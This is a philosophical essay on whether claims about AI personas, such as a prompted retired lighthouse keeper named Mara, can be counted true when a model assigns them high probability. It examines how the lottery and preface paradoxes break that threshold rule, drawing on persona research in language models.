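# Truth by high probability for AI personas: the lottery paradox and the failure of conjunctions

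## Personas, samples and the threshold rule

A language model can generate text as a character, such as a historical figure, a person a user has made up, or the helpful assistant most people meet in a chatbot. The text that sets up the character fixes a few facts and leaves nearly everything else open. The model fills in the rest when asked, often differently from one run to the next. This raises the question of which claims about the character are true. One answer counts a claim as true of the character when the model assigns it a high enough probability. This answer runs into a problem like the lottery paradox, a puzzle about belief in which many claims are each very probable but cannot all be true together.

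### From context to sample

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define such a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the tokens so far (the context), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the network turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers updates that vector with information from earlier in the context, and a final matrix converts the result into probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

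Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. It repeats this until the reply is complete. A sample is one continuation drawn this way from the model's output distribution in a given context. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the context and the tokens before it. If a reply starts with "In" with probability 0.5, and "March" follows with probability 0.2, then the opening "In March" has probability 0.1. A claim can usually be worded in many ways, so the probability that a character claims to have been born in March is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that make that claim.

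Most systems also have a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and repeated runs give nearly the same output. Any probability for a claim therefore depends on the model, the context and the sampling method.

### What a persona is

A persona is the character a language model presents in a conversation, including its default assistant character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why models have such characters. The first phase of training rewards accurate prediction of text, and it is easier to predict a speech or a forum argument with some grasp of what the speaker believes and wants. Models thus learn to simulate many characters. Post-training, the later phase that turns the raw predictor into a product, refines one of them, the Assistant.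 A chatbot user is therefore talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates.

The formal statement of *the persona selection model* is a claim about probabilities. Pre-training gives a language model a distribution over personas. Each post-training example raises the weight of the personas that would have given the reply in that example and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the details of the conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given run.

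Other researchers have looked for personas in models' internal activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or malice. Shifting the activations in that direction changes the model's behaviour across unrelated topics. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and computed average activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles. The leading dimension had bards and ghosts at one end and roles close to the default Assistant, such as evaluators and reviewers, at the other. Models also drifted along this dimension during conversations, especially when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings or were emotionally vulnerable.

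A handful of such dimensions can describe a character as informal or systematic, solitary or sociable, but they are unlikely to encode details such as a birthday. Judging by this work, a persona keeps its temperament, values and manner from one conversation to another, and the model supplies many of the details only when a question requires them.

### Characters with open facts

Fictional characters are incomplete. Conan Doyle never settled how many hairs Sherlock Holmes has on his head, and no amount of rereading will settle it now. A living detective has some definite number of hairs at any moment, whether or not anyone has counted. Holmes, on the usual view, has no number in particular, even though it is true in the stories that he is an ordinary human being with hair. (For philosophers who model fiction by possible worlds, as Haraldsen (2017), in *The Truth about Sherlock Holmes*, does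 in the tradition of David Lewis, the number can differ from world to world.)

A persona is incomplete too, but anyone can ask it about a missing detail and it will answer. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised a customer a delivery in person and added that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. A language model wears no clothes, and the persona acquired this outfit in the course of the reply.

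Mara is a simpler case. Her four-line prompt gives her name and occupation, retired lighthouse keeper, places her in a village near her old lighthouse, describes her as patient and dry, and instructs the model to answer in her voice. Nothing in the prompt indicates her birthday, so when a user asks for it, one sample may contain 9 March and the next 2 November.

Beckmann and Butlin would call Mara a role and keep the word "persona" for stable profiles that recur across conversations, such as the helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the term as vague and associates it with the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The broad use, which covers both Mara and the Assistant, is suitable here because prompted roles and default assistants both have facts that nobody has specified.

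Researchers who use personas in place of survey respondents have had to deal with this openness. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) gave models long first-person life stories to continue from. Even a long story may omit the narrator's age or income. They reasoned that a persona, unlike a human respondent with definite traits, calls for a probability distribution over traits, so they asked each persona the same demographic question several times and kept the spread of answers.

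### The game of twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the same openness with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and ought to stick to it. On their account, a chatbot told to think of an object without naming it doesn't pick one. It generates each answer to fit the answers already given, and each answer shrinks the set of objects that remain possible.

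Suppose now that the human gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers. If the human then regenerates the reply, the software samples it again, so the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. If the chatbot had settled on an object at the start, its answer would not change.

According to a footnote in the paper, designers can easily remove the effect, for instance by letting the model record its object in a monologue hidden from the user. The example therefore concerns choices that appear nowhere in the context, and whether a model can hold such a choice internally is an empirical question.

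Mara's birthday works like the object in the game. Before anyone asks, a range of dates fit her four lines, and the model samples one when someone asks. The date is then in the context, and her later replies will mostly be consistent with it. The remaining question is what is true of her before the draw, when the conversation contains no date.

### The threshold rule

It is hard to accept that nothing is true of Mara beyond her four lines. She has surely seen a storm at sea and surely had parents, though the prompt mentions neither. *The persona selection model* recommends predicting an AI assistant by asking what the Assistant would do, and this advice is of little use unless there are facts about the Assistant beyond what somebody wrote down.

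If a single sample determines the facts about a persona, too much comes out true, because every random detail in the sample counts as a fact. If Mara was born on 9 March in one sample, then that is her birthday until a user regenerates the response and gets one in which she was born in November. The same goes for her cousin's name and the brand of tea she drinks.

The unanimity rule considers all the samples at once. A profile is one complete, consistent way of filling in everything under discussion about a persona, and the rule counts a claim as true of the persona if and only if it holds in every profile with a probability above zero. This makes too few claims true. The last step of a standard language model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability above zero, so bizarre continuations are very improbable but not impossible. They include one in which Mara spent her whole career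 on a windless lake and another in which she admits that she invented the lighthouse. Shanahan and colleagues remark that at any time only a tiny subset of the possible characters has a probability "significantly above zero", but under the unanimity rule a claim that fails for any of the others is not true. An engineer can cut off the improbable tokens before each draw, which would make some claims about Mara true again, but her past would then depend on where the engineer had set the cut-off.

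The threshold rule ignores the bizarre profiles without trusting any single sample. For a fixed number t above one half and below 1:

*A claim A is true of a persona if and only if P(A) ≥ t.*

If the threshold t is 0.95 and Mara has seen a storm with probability 0.99, then it is true of her that she has seen one, even if an occasional sample contradicts it. If she has a sister with probability 0.6, then neither the claim that she has a sister nor its negation, at 0.4, reaches the threshold, so neither is true of her. The rule therefore leaves some facts about a character open, as one would want from an account of somebody incomplete, and identifies which ones.

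The threshold rule also has some logical merits. A claim and its negation can't both be true of Mara when t is above one half, because their probabilities add up to 1 and so can't both reach t. Whatever follows from a true claim is also true of her. If A entails B, then B holds in every profile in which A holds, so B is at least as probable as A. For example, if it is true that Mara has seen a storm at sea, it is true that she has seen the sea.

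The choice of t is harder to defend. Nothing in a language model makes 0.95 a better choice than 0.9, yet a claim with a probability of 0.93 is true of Mara if t is 0.9 but open if t is 0.95. A supporter can answer that many useful concepts have an arbitrary boundary. That is a fair answer for a borderline claim about a sister, but it doesn't address difficulties that arise for every value of t.

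### Two probabilities for one claim

The letter P in the rule can stand for two quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Profile probability is the share of probability held by the profiles in which a claim holds. List the profiles and give them weights that add up to 1; the profile probability of A is the sum of the weights of those in which A holds. With only two matters under discussion, Mara's sister and her ability to swim, there are four profiles, and the weights might be these:

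| Profile | Weight |
|---|---|
| Has a sister, can swim | 0.55 |
| Has a sister, cannot swim | 0.05 |
| No sister, can swim | 0.35 |
| No sister, cannot swim | 0.05 |

The profile probability that Mara has a sister is then 0.60, and that she can swim is 0.90. Both probabilities come from the same distribution, as does the probability of any combination of the two claims.

One could estimate such values by having the model complete a fixed questionnaire about Mara in a single continuation, repeating this many times from the same starting context, discarding inconsistent questionnaires, and calculating the share of the rest in which each claim holds. With 1,000 usable questionnaires and a claim that holds in 95 per cent of them, the standard error is about 0.7 of a percentage point, so a claim close to the threshold can fall on the wrong side by chance. The closest existing method is that of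 Moon and colleagues, who sampled roughly 10,000 backstories, many from an open request such as "Tell me about yourself". Each backstory settles several facts about one narrator together but leaves others open.

Several recent papers describe models in terms that suit this definition. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats the next turn of a pretrained model as a mixture over implicit author states, and *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that the distribution over latent characters is not uniform. *R²A* (2026) writes the idea as a formula:

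π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) · P(τ | x, z) dz

Here τ is the model's behaviour, x the task and context, p the description of the persona, and z a persona state. The first factor under the integral is the probability of each state, and the second is the probability of the behaviour given that state. The paper uses this formula to describe what the model does overall, and does not claim that the network contains two separate parts. A state z may specify less than a profile does. It might amount to "a laconic woman in her seventies" and leave her birthday to be sampled, so the weights of the profiles depend on both factors.

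Answer probability is the probability that the model affirms a claim when asked about that claim alone. A user opens a fresh conversation with Mara's four lines, asks whether she can swim, and notes the probability of a yes. The user then asks about the sister in another fresh conversation. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) built a survey platform that estimates distributions for a persona's traits in two ways. If the software exposes the model's token probabilities, the platform gets the distribution over the permitted answers from one pass through the network. If not, it repeats the question N times and counts the answers, whose frequencies approach the same distribution as N grows.

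Answer probabilities are appealing mainly because they take little compute to obtain. But the values for different questions need not come from a single distribution, because each question creates its own context. The Anamnesis platform, for example, stores a separate distribution for each demographic trait. When a researcher wants women aged 18 to 24, one of its selection methods multiplies the probability for the sex by the probability for the age. The product is the probability of having both traits only if the two are independent. When the personas answer an opinion survey, the platform instead adds each question and answer to the context before it asks the next question. Later answers can then depend on earlier ones, which makes a finished survey closer to a profile.

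Both quantities also depend on which model plays Mara. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* points out that post-training aims at predictable behaviour, including similar replies to the same prompt. A post-trained model may therefore favour a few dates where a pretrained model would spread its answers over many. More claims about Mara would then pass the threshold, even though her four lines are the same.

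### The rule and the Lockean thesis

The threshold rule takes its form from a view about belief. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, traces the modern version of that view to Richard Foley, who named it after some suggestive remarks by John Locke. According to the Lockean thesis, a person can rationally believe something exactly when she can rationally have a high enough credence in it, where a credence is a degree of confidence measured as a probability. Philosophers dispute how high is sufficient, but generally place the threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Foley also held a companion view, the Threshold View, that believing something consists in being confident enough of it. The rule for personas resembles the Threshold View more than the Lockean thesis because it is an account of what truth consists in, as the Threshold View is of belief.

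Someone who is 99 per cent confident that a retired lighthouse keeper down the road has seen a storm may rationally believe it and still be wrong, because the keeper's past doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. But Mara has no past independent of the distribution. If the threshold rule is correct, the profiles in which she has seen a storm make it true that she has, and the remaining 1 per cent of the probability is not a chance of being wrong about her.

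## The lottery argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in a talk in 1959 and first published it in 1961. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, recounts this history and gives a version that Kyburg wrote in 1970. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999999. If a high probability is ever enough for accepting a statement, it is enough to accept that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Kyburg then adds the common principle that if two statements are acceptable, so is their conjunction. Applying this principle repeatedly makes it acceptable that no ticket will win, although one certainly will.

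Kyburg asked what a person should accept about a draw with a definite result. The threshold rule is about what is true of a character, but Mara's birthday creates a similar problem for it.

### Mara's birthday

Suppose that Mara's profiles spread evenly over the 365 days of an ordinary year and that the threshold t is 0.99. The argument has four premises:

1. Threshold rule: a claim is true of a persona if and only if its profile probability is at least t.
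2. Conjunction closure: if each of several claims is true of a persona, so is their conjunction.
3. Consistency: no contradiction is true of a persona.
4. Probability axioms: no probability is negative, a claim that holds in every profile has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive claims holds is the sum of their probabilities.

The contradiction takes eight lines.

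| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | For each day d, Mara was born on d with probability 1/365. | Even spread |
| b | For each day d, she was not born on d with probability 364/365, about 0.997. | Line a, probability axioms |
| c | For each day d, it is true of Mara that she was not born on d. | Line b, threshold rule |
| d | It is true of Mara that she was not born on 1 January, nor on 2 January, and so on to 31 December. | Line c, conjunction closure |
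| e | She was born on one of the 365 days with probability 1. | Line a, probability axioms |
| f | It is true of Mara that she was born on one of the 365 days. | Line e, threshold rule |
| g | It is true of Mara that she was born on one of the 365 days and on none of them. | Lines d and f, conjunction closure |
| h | What line g counts as true of Mara is a contradiction, so it is not true of her. | Consistency |

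Lines g and h cannot both be right, so anyone who accepts the even spread has to give up a premise. The 365 denials are a lottery case, which is a set of claims that each reach the threshold but cannot all hold together, given something else that is true of the persona (here, that she has a birthday).

The claim that Mara was born on none of the first three days of the year has a probability of 362/365, about 0.992, and is true of her under the threshold rule. Adding a fourth day lowers the probability to 361/365, about 0.989. Conjunction closure makes this longer claim true, but the threshold rule does not, so these two premises conflict even without the consistency premise. Lissia, in *Cut-off points for the rational believer*, states the paradox about belief in this shorter way: one should believe that all the tickets will lose, by closure, and should not believe it, because its probability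 is zero.

The longer derivation is still useful because it needs only half of the threshold rule, the claim that a high probability is enough for truth. It therefore also works against someone who thinks that a few improbable claims about Mara are true for some other reason. Silva likewise uses the lottery against one half of the Lockean thesis, the claim that high confidence is enough for rational belief.

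### Every threshold below 1

A higher threshold t only requires a bigger lottery. With n equally probable options, the denial of each has probability 1 − 1/n, which is at least t when n is at least 1/(1 − t). *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) uses the same construction for belief, with a lottery of 1/ε tickets, rounded up, for any threshold 1 − ε. The last column of the table lists details about Mara that would provide a large enough lottery if the model spread its answers evenly.

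| Threshold | Equal options needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | The last digit of her telephone number |
| 0.95 | 20 | Which of 20 cottages in the village is hers |
| 0.99 | 100 | The last two digits of her telephone number |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | The last three digits of her telephone number |

A supporter who raises t to 0.999 deals with the birthday, since 0.997 is now too low, but not with the telephone number.

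Conjunction closure and the threshold rule still conflict when the probabilities are uneven, as they are in real models. Suppose the model gives 14 March a probability of 0.02 and divides the rest evenly among the other 364 days. The denial that Mara was born on 14 March then has a probability of 0.98, below the 0.99 threshold, so it is no longer true of her. The other 364 denials still pass. Together with the claim that she has a birthday, they entail that she was born on 14 March, so closure makes this true of her at a probability of 0.02. The outright contradiction has gone, but the conflict remains until the most likely day's probability reaches 0.99.

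A model that always chose among five equally probable dates would avoid the problem for birthdays, since each denial would have a probability of only 0.8. But the problem returns when dates are combined with other details. Five dates, five names for Mara's cousin and five brands of tea make 125 combinations. If these are equally probable, each has a probability of 0.008, and its denial has a probability of 0.992. The supporter must then accept as true, for each combination, that it is not Mara's.

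With finitely many profiles, all the truths about a persona can hold together exactly when some profile has a probability greater than 1 − t. If no profile does, the claim ruling out each one has a probability of at least t and so counts as true, and together these claims rule out every profile. If some profile does, every true claim must hold in it, because a claim that failed there would have a probability below t. At a threshold of 0.99, one complete version of Mara would need more than 1 per cent of the probability. That is possible when only two or three questions are under discussion, but it becomes unlikely as more are added.

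### Which premise to doubt

According to Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, the earliest response to the lottery argument was to abandon the conjunction principle, most later philosophers thought this gave up too much and tried to replace the threshold instead, and very few have wanted to allow belief in contradictions. How plausible each premise is changes when the believer is an AI persona.

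The probability axioms are the safest of the four premises, because profile probabilities are shares of one total and so obey the axioms automatically. People's degrees of confidence often violate the axioms, and a model's answers to separate questions may too.

Consistency looks more doubtful, since some characters do have contradictory facts. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a single wound but put it in his shoulder at one point and in his leg at another. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, proposes dividing an inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments and counting a claim as true if it is true in at least one of them. It is then true that Watson's wound was in his shoulder and true that it was in his leg, but not true that he was wounded in both places. Even this tolerant treatment keeps the contradiction itself out of the story, by giving up conjunction closure. Watson's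 case also differs from Mara's because Conan Doyle wrote both descriptions of the wound, whereas each of Mara's profiles is consistent and the conflict appears only when the threshold rule combines them.

A supporter of the threshold rule gains nothing by giving up consistency, because the rule itself excludes contradictions. A contradiction holds in no profile, so its probability is zero.

Conjunction closure is the premise Kyburg blamed, and he accused those who insist on it everywhere of "conjunctivitis". The immediate objection to the premise is that small shortfalls from certainty add up. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (2013), a formal treatment of default reasoning, gives each conclusion that a particular person will not win an error bound of ε, and the conclusion that nobody will win a bound of a million times ε. Each of Mara's denials falls short of certainty by 1/365. No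 two of them can be false in the same profile, so the 365 shortfalls add up to 1 and the conjunction has a probability of zero.

This is a good reason for a cautious person not to accept a long conjunction, but less clearly a reason to think that a conjunction of truths is not true. If it is true that Mara is patient and true that she is dry, it is hard to say what else would have to be true for her to be patient and dry.

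For a set of beliefs defined by a threshold, closure under conjunction is equivalent to closure under deduction in general, as *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) points out. Whatever follows from a single true claim about Mara is still true of her, but a supporter who drops conjunction closure loses the guarantee for reasoning from several premises. It might be true that she was on duty every Christmas, and true that if she was on duty every Christmas she never spent one with her sister, yet not true that she never spent one with her sister.

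The remaining option, the threshold rule, has a respectable precedent in the theory of vagueness. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), Lewis considers Fred, a borderline case of baldness, and all the reasonable ways of drawing a line between bald and not bald. He observes that people treat "Fred is bald" more or less as simply true if it is true on a large enough part of that range, and he calls such a sentence "true enough". The threshold rule is close to this, with profiles in place of ways of drawing the line. But Lewis is describing how people treat a sentence, and he adds that they sometimes get into trouble, because reasoning that preserves truth does not always preserve being true enough.

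He has in mind puzzles such as the sorites, in which adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet a thousand grains are a heap. Lissia argues that the lottery paradox is itself a sorites, with rational belief in place of truth. Her translation also works for Mara. The claim that Mara was not born on 4 January is logically equivalent to the conditional "if her birthday isn't among the first three days of the year, it isn't among the first four". Someone who takes all 365 such steps concludes that Mara has no birthday.

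Dana Nelkin, in a chapter of Douven's collection, raises another objection to the threshold. She thinks it is rational to believe that she will be in Munich next month, since she has made plans and has a receipt for her plane ticket, even though flights get cancelled. She does not think it is rational to believe that her ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose, although this is more probable, because the only evidence for it is statistical. She argues that someone who believes something on statistical evidence alone cannot suppose that there is any causal or explanatory connection between the belief and the fact that makes it true.

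Mara's case has a similar contrast. Her work at the lighthouse explains why she has seen a storm, but nothing about her explains why she was not born on 9 March. Nelkin's reason doesn't apply here, though, because she is worried about a gap between a belief and a separate fact, and the threshold rule leaves no such gap. Nelkin's contrast may still show that truth should not be defined by frequency, but fixing this would require a different rule, not just a different threshold.

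### Setting the threshold at 1

Setting t to 1 does block the derivation, because the denials have probability 364/365 and line c is then false. Conjunction closure also holds. If several claims each have probability 1, the profiles in which any of them fails have total probability 0, so the conjunction also has probability 1. Lissia lists several philosophers who have defended this setting for belief, including Peter Gärdenfors and Bas van Fraassen. The setting even gives a sensible result for the birthday, because it leaves all 365 dates open.

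But with t at 1, the threshold rule becomes the unanimity rule, and a single exception keeps a claim from being true. Kyburg considered the corresponding proposal about belief in 1963 and replied that it would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world around them. The unanimity rule leaves at least as few truths about Mara. The claim that she has seen a storm has a probability of 0.99, so it is no longer true. Because of the rare bizarre profile, it isn't even true that she kept a lighthouse. The claims that remain true are mostly ones that every complete profile must include, such as that she was born on some day.

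The reply also makes the truth about Mara depend heavily on how the software samples. If a fixed questionnaire about her comes back the same every time at temperature zero, a single profile has all the probability and everything in it is true of her, including her cousin's name. At an ordinary temperature, hardly anything in the profile is true of her. A threshold of 0.99 is also sensitive to temperature, but under it a claim can still be true if one sample in a billion contradicts it.

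Gao's *Credal sensitivism* describes a view on which belief requires maximal confidence, but confidence changes with context, including which possibilities of error are salient. Someone might then be certain that a shop is open until a friend mentions the public holiday. An account of truth by high probability can't soften a certainty requirement in this way, because the probability of Mara's storm stays at 0.99 even when nobody is thinking about a keeper who saw only calm seas.

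### Why truth is worse off than belief

In Kyburg's lottery the conflict is among someone's beliefs. Suppose a man has no idea when his neighbour was born and believes, of each day of the year, that it is not her birthday. Exactly one of these 365 beliefs is false, and her birth certificate would show which. Philosophers disagree about whether he is reasonable. In the 1965 note that introduced the related paradox of the preface, Makinson argued that an author who expects errors in his own book is "being rational even though inconsistent". Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, also argues that it can be rational to believe a set of propositions that one knows to be inconsistent. Whether or not the man is reasonable, the facts about his neighbour's birthday are consistent.

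The threshold rule makes all 365 denials about Mara's birthday true, so none of them is a mistake. It also makes it true that she has a birthday. Each profile is consistent with 364 of the denials and inconsistent with one, so no profile fits all the truths. Adding another profile wouldn't help, because one that fit them all would have to describe a woman who was born on one of the days of the year and on none of them. The man next door can be defended on the grounds that an imperfect set of beliefs may be the best he can do with his evidence. That defence doesn't apply to Mara, because truths about a character aren't anyone's attempt to get something else right.

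For example, suppose a user asks Mara for her birthday and the sampled answer is 9 March. According to the rule, that date was not her birthday when the user asked, and neither was 2 November or any other day. Once the date is in the context, it becomes true that she was born on 9 March. So she cannot answer the question correctly, but whatever date she gives then becomes correct because she gave it.

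A supporter could reply that "true of a persona" is only a technical label for a high probability, and that the claims it covers need not together describe a possible character. This avoids the contradiction but gives up most of the label's purpose. The rule was meant to describe Mara beyond her four lines, and a set of claims that nobody could satisfy together does not describe anyone. Separate probabilities would still help a user guess her next answer, but the user could get those from the distribution without calling any claim true.

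### A birthday on no particular day

The derivation has a second odd result, which does not depend on conjunction closure. It is true that Mara was born on 1 January or 2 January or one of the other days, but it is not true of any single day that she was born on it. The disjunction has a probability of 1, while each day has a probability of about 0.003. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* treats this as the dual of the usual lottery paradox: somebody will probably win, but no single entrant is likely to win.

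The unanimity rule also allows a disjunction to be true when none of its disjuncts is. Every profile gives Mara some birthday, so it is true that she has one, but no single date appears in all of them. Fred's case is similar. Lewis allows people to treat a sentence as simply true if it holds wherever the line between bald and not bald is drawn. "Fred is bald or not bald" meets that condition, but neither "Fred is bald" nor "Fred is not bald" does. Anyone who thinks that Sherlock Holmes has either an odd or an even number of hairs, but that neither is true in the stories, already accepts a true disjunction of this kind. Such disjunctions may be what one should expect for an incomplete character, and it would be unfair to count them against the threshold rule alone.

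The two rules differ over individual dates. Under unanimity, neither "Mara was born on 9 March" nor its negation is true, so she can give that date without contradicting anything that was already true of her. Under the threshold rule at 0.99, the negation is true for each of the 365 days, so any date she gives contradicts something that was already true of her.

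## Long descriptions and the preface argument

No profile fits all 365 denials about Mara's birthday, because she was born on one of those days. The items in an ordinary character description are different, because their writer intends them all to be true together. A long description is still a problem for the threshold rule, for a reason that first came up in the preface paradox, a puzzle about an honest author.

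Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes a writer who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that this one contains a mistake, and he says so in the preface. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. Makinson uses no probabilities. As a tentative solution, he separates the claim that each belief is rational from the claim that the whole set is rational. He thinks the example supports only the first, and he accepts the "perhaps unwelcome" result that the writer must change his beliefs if he wants a rational set.

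### A hundred traits

Suppose a game studio expands Mara's four lines into a list of 100 traits. She is left-handed, distrusts weather forecasts, takes her tea black, and so on. Each trait has a profile probability of 0.97, the traits are independent, and the threshold t is 0.95. Each trait is then true of Mara. The probability that she has all of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048, so the description as a whole is not true of her. The claim that at least one item is wrong has a probability of about 0.952, which is just above t, so that claim is true.

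Conjunction closure turns these 101 truths into a contradiction. On average, a profile is wrong on three of the items, and only about one profile in 21, by weight, is right on all of them.

The conflict with closure starts much earlier, at two traits, because their joint probability of 0.941 is below the threshold. With 2 to 98 traits, neither the description nor its negation reaches 0.95, so the rule leaves open whether Mara fits the description even though every trait in it is true of her. From 99 traits on, it is true under the rule that she does not fit it.

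Makinson's distinction helps less here than it does for the author. Whether a set of beliefs is rational can depend on how the beliefs fit together, but for a list to be true, it seems enough that each item is true. Also, as with the birthday denials, none of the items counts as a mistake under the rule, so the studio has nothing to strike out.

### When the traits are not independent

The figure of 0.048 depends on the assumption of independence. Without it, the separate probabilities only confine the conjunction to a range. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, use the standard limits, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

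max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ min(P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ))

The upper bound holds because a conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable member. The lower bound comes from adding up the traits' chances of failing. With 20 traits at 0.97, each has a 3 per cent chance of failing. If no two ever fail in the same profile, the chance that at least one fails is 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that a profile fits the whole description.

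| Traits at 0.97 | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.941 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 34 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.97 |

Makinson later proposed keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule. By the lower bound, each new item lowers the conjunction's probability by at most the amount by which the item's own probability falls short of 1.

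The correlation between the traits determines where in the range a description's probability falls. Suppose the model plays Mara perfectly in 97 per cent of profiles and answers as a generic chatbot in the rest. All 20 traits then fail together, so the description has a probability of 0.97 and is true of her at a threshold of 0.95. If the model instead gets her left-handedness wrong in one profile and her black tea wrong in another, and such slips are independent, the probability is 0.54. If it makes at most one slip per profile, the probability is 0.40. Each trait scores 0.97 in all three cases, so separate trait scores are not enough to certify the character as a whole. That requires checking all the traits together in each of many profiles.

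### How this differs from the lottery

In a preface case, each claim reaches the threshold and the claims could all be true together, but probably are not. Mara's 100 independent traits are an example, because the profiles that fit the whole list have a total probability of 4.8 per cent. Adding "at least one item is wrong" to the list makes it inconsistent, but that claim is only probable. The birthday denials, by contrast, conflict with a claim that holds in every profile, that Mara has a birthday.

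We may not be able to tell which kind of case it is from the individual probabilities. With 34 or more traits at 0.97 each, the lower bound on the probability that all of them hold together is zero, so there may be no profile that fits the whole list.

The birthday denials always lie exactly on the lower bound, because their probabilities add up to 364, which is n − 1, however the model distributes its dates. One denial can become more probable only if another becomes less probable, so better training couldn't make all 365 more probable at once. It could make all 100 traits more probable, and if it raised their probabilities far enough, the preface case would disappear.

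The lottery argument relied only on the claim that a high probability is enough for truth. The preface argument works against the other half of the threshold rule, the claim that truth requires a high probability. Someone might hold that Mara's traits are true of her because the studio wrote them down, but that nothing improbable is true of her. By conjunction closure, the whole description is then true of her, but its probability is only 0.048, which contradicts the second claim. Bonzio and colleagues make the corresponding point about belief and quote Foley's remark that the two paradoxes "create a pincer movement on the Lockean thesis".

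### How probable each item must be

Bonzio and colleagues then ask how probable each statement must be to guarantee that the conjunction of all n reaches the threshold. Their answer, with t for the threshold, is

s = (n + t − 1) / n

This amounts to dividing the permitted shortfall, 1 − t, equally among the items. At t = 0.95, a list of 100 items can have a total shortfall of 0.05, or 0.0005 each, so every item needs a probability of 0.9995. Ten items need 0.995 each, and a thousand need 0.99995. Independence barely lowers the requirement. If the 100 items are independent, each needs a probability equal to the hundredth root of 0.95, about 0.99949.

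The items can have unequal shares of the total shortfall from 1. If the first item has a probability of 0.975, the second 0.9875, and each further item half the shortfall of the one before, the list can continue forever without the probability of its conjunction falling below 0.95.

When a model fills in a questionnaire about Mara in one continuation, the probability of the whole is the product of each answer's probability given the answers before it. Bonzio and colleagues discuss a theorem by Gerhard Schurz that applies here and does not assume independence. If no item has a conditional probability above a limit τ, the probability of a conjunction of more than log t / log τ items must fall below the threshold t. With τ at 0.999 and t at 0.95, a description can have at most 51 items.

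Bonzio and colleagues call the resulting position "quasi-dogmatism", the view that a rational person believes only what is nearly certain. They present it as something one must accept to keep both conjunction closure and the Lockean thesis, and do not argue that keeping both justifies accepting it.

For a persona, even checking that the model meets the requirement takes many samples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that one trait fails no more than once in 2,000 profiles, a tester would need about 6,000 sampled profiles with no failures. Testing the description directly takes far fewer, since 59 profiles in a row that fit all of it would show, with the same confidence, that its probability is at least 0.95.

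The proposal also uses two thresholds, a high one for the items and a lower one for their conjunction, but the rule for personas has only one. If t stays at 0.95, a trait at 0.97 is true of Mara, and closure still fails for a long list of such traits. If the studio raises t to 0.9995 to exclude those traits, it also excludes the conjunction, which is only guaranteed to reach 0.95. The formula identifies descriptions for which closure holds, but it doesn't make closure hold in general.

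The level s also rises with the length of the list. Bonzio and colleagues point out that an author who can accept a whole book may be unable to accept it after adding one more well-supported statement. That may be tolerable for belief, but it would be strange if whether Mara is left-handed depended on how many other things the studio had written about her. Bonzio and colleagues avoid the dependence on length with a second result, in which each belief falls short of certainty by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. A language model calculates with ordinary numbers of limited precision, so this result can't be applied to Mara.

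### Scoring a character sentence by sentence

Tests of how well a model stays in character have often given a whole response one score. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) scores each sentence instead. The researchers gave models 15 personalities, a high, a neutral and a low version of each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. The models answered interview questions and wrote essays and social media posts in character, with 30 runs for each task and personality. GPT-4o then rated every sentence from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. The accuracy score is the share of sentences whose rating falls in the correct third of the scale. Six people also compared 250 pairs of sentences, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.76.

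When GPT-4o itself played the personalities, its accuracy was 0.73 in interviews, 0.58 in essays and 0.52 in social media posts. It scored highest on the high versions, at 0.93 or more in every task, and lowest on the neutral ones, at 0.40 in interviews and about 0.2 in the other two tasks. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the study, so the figures now matter less than the method.

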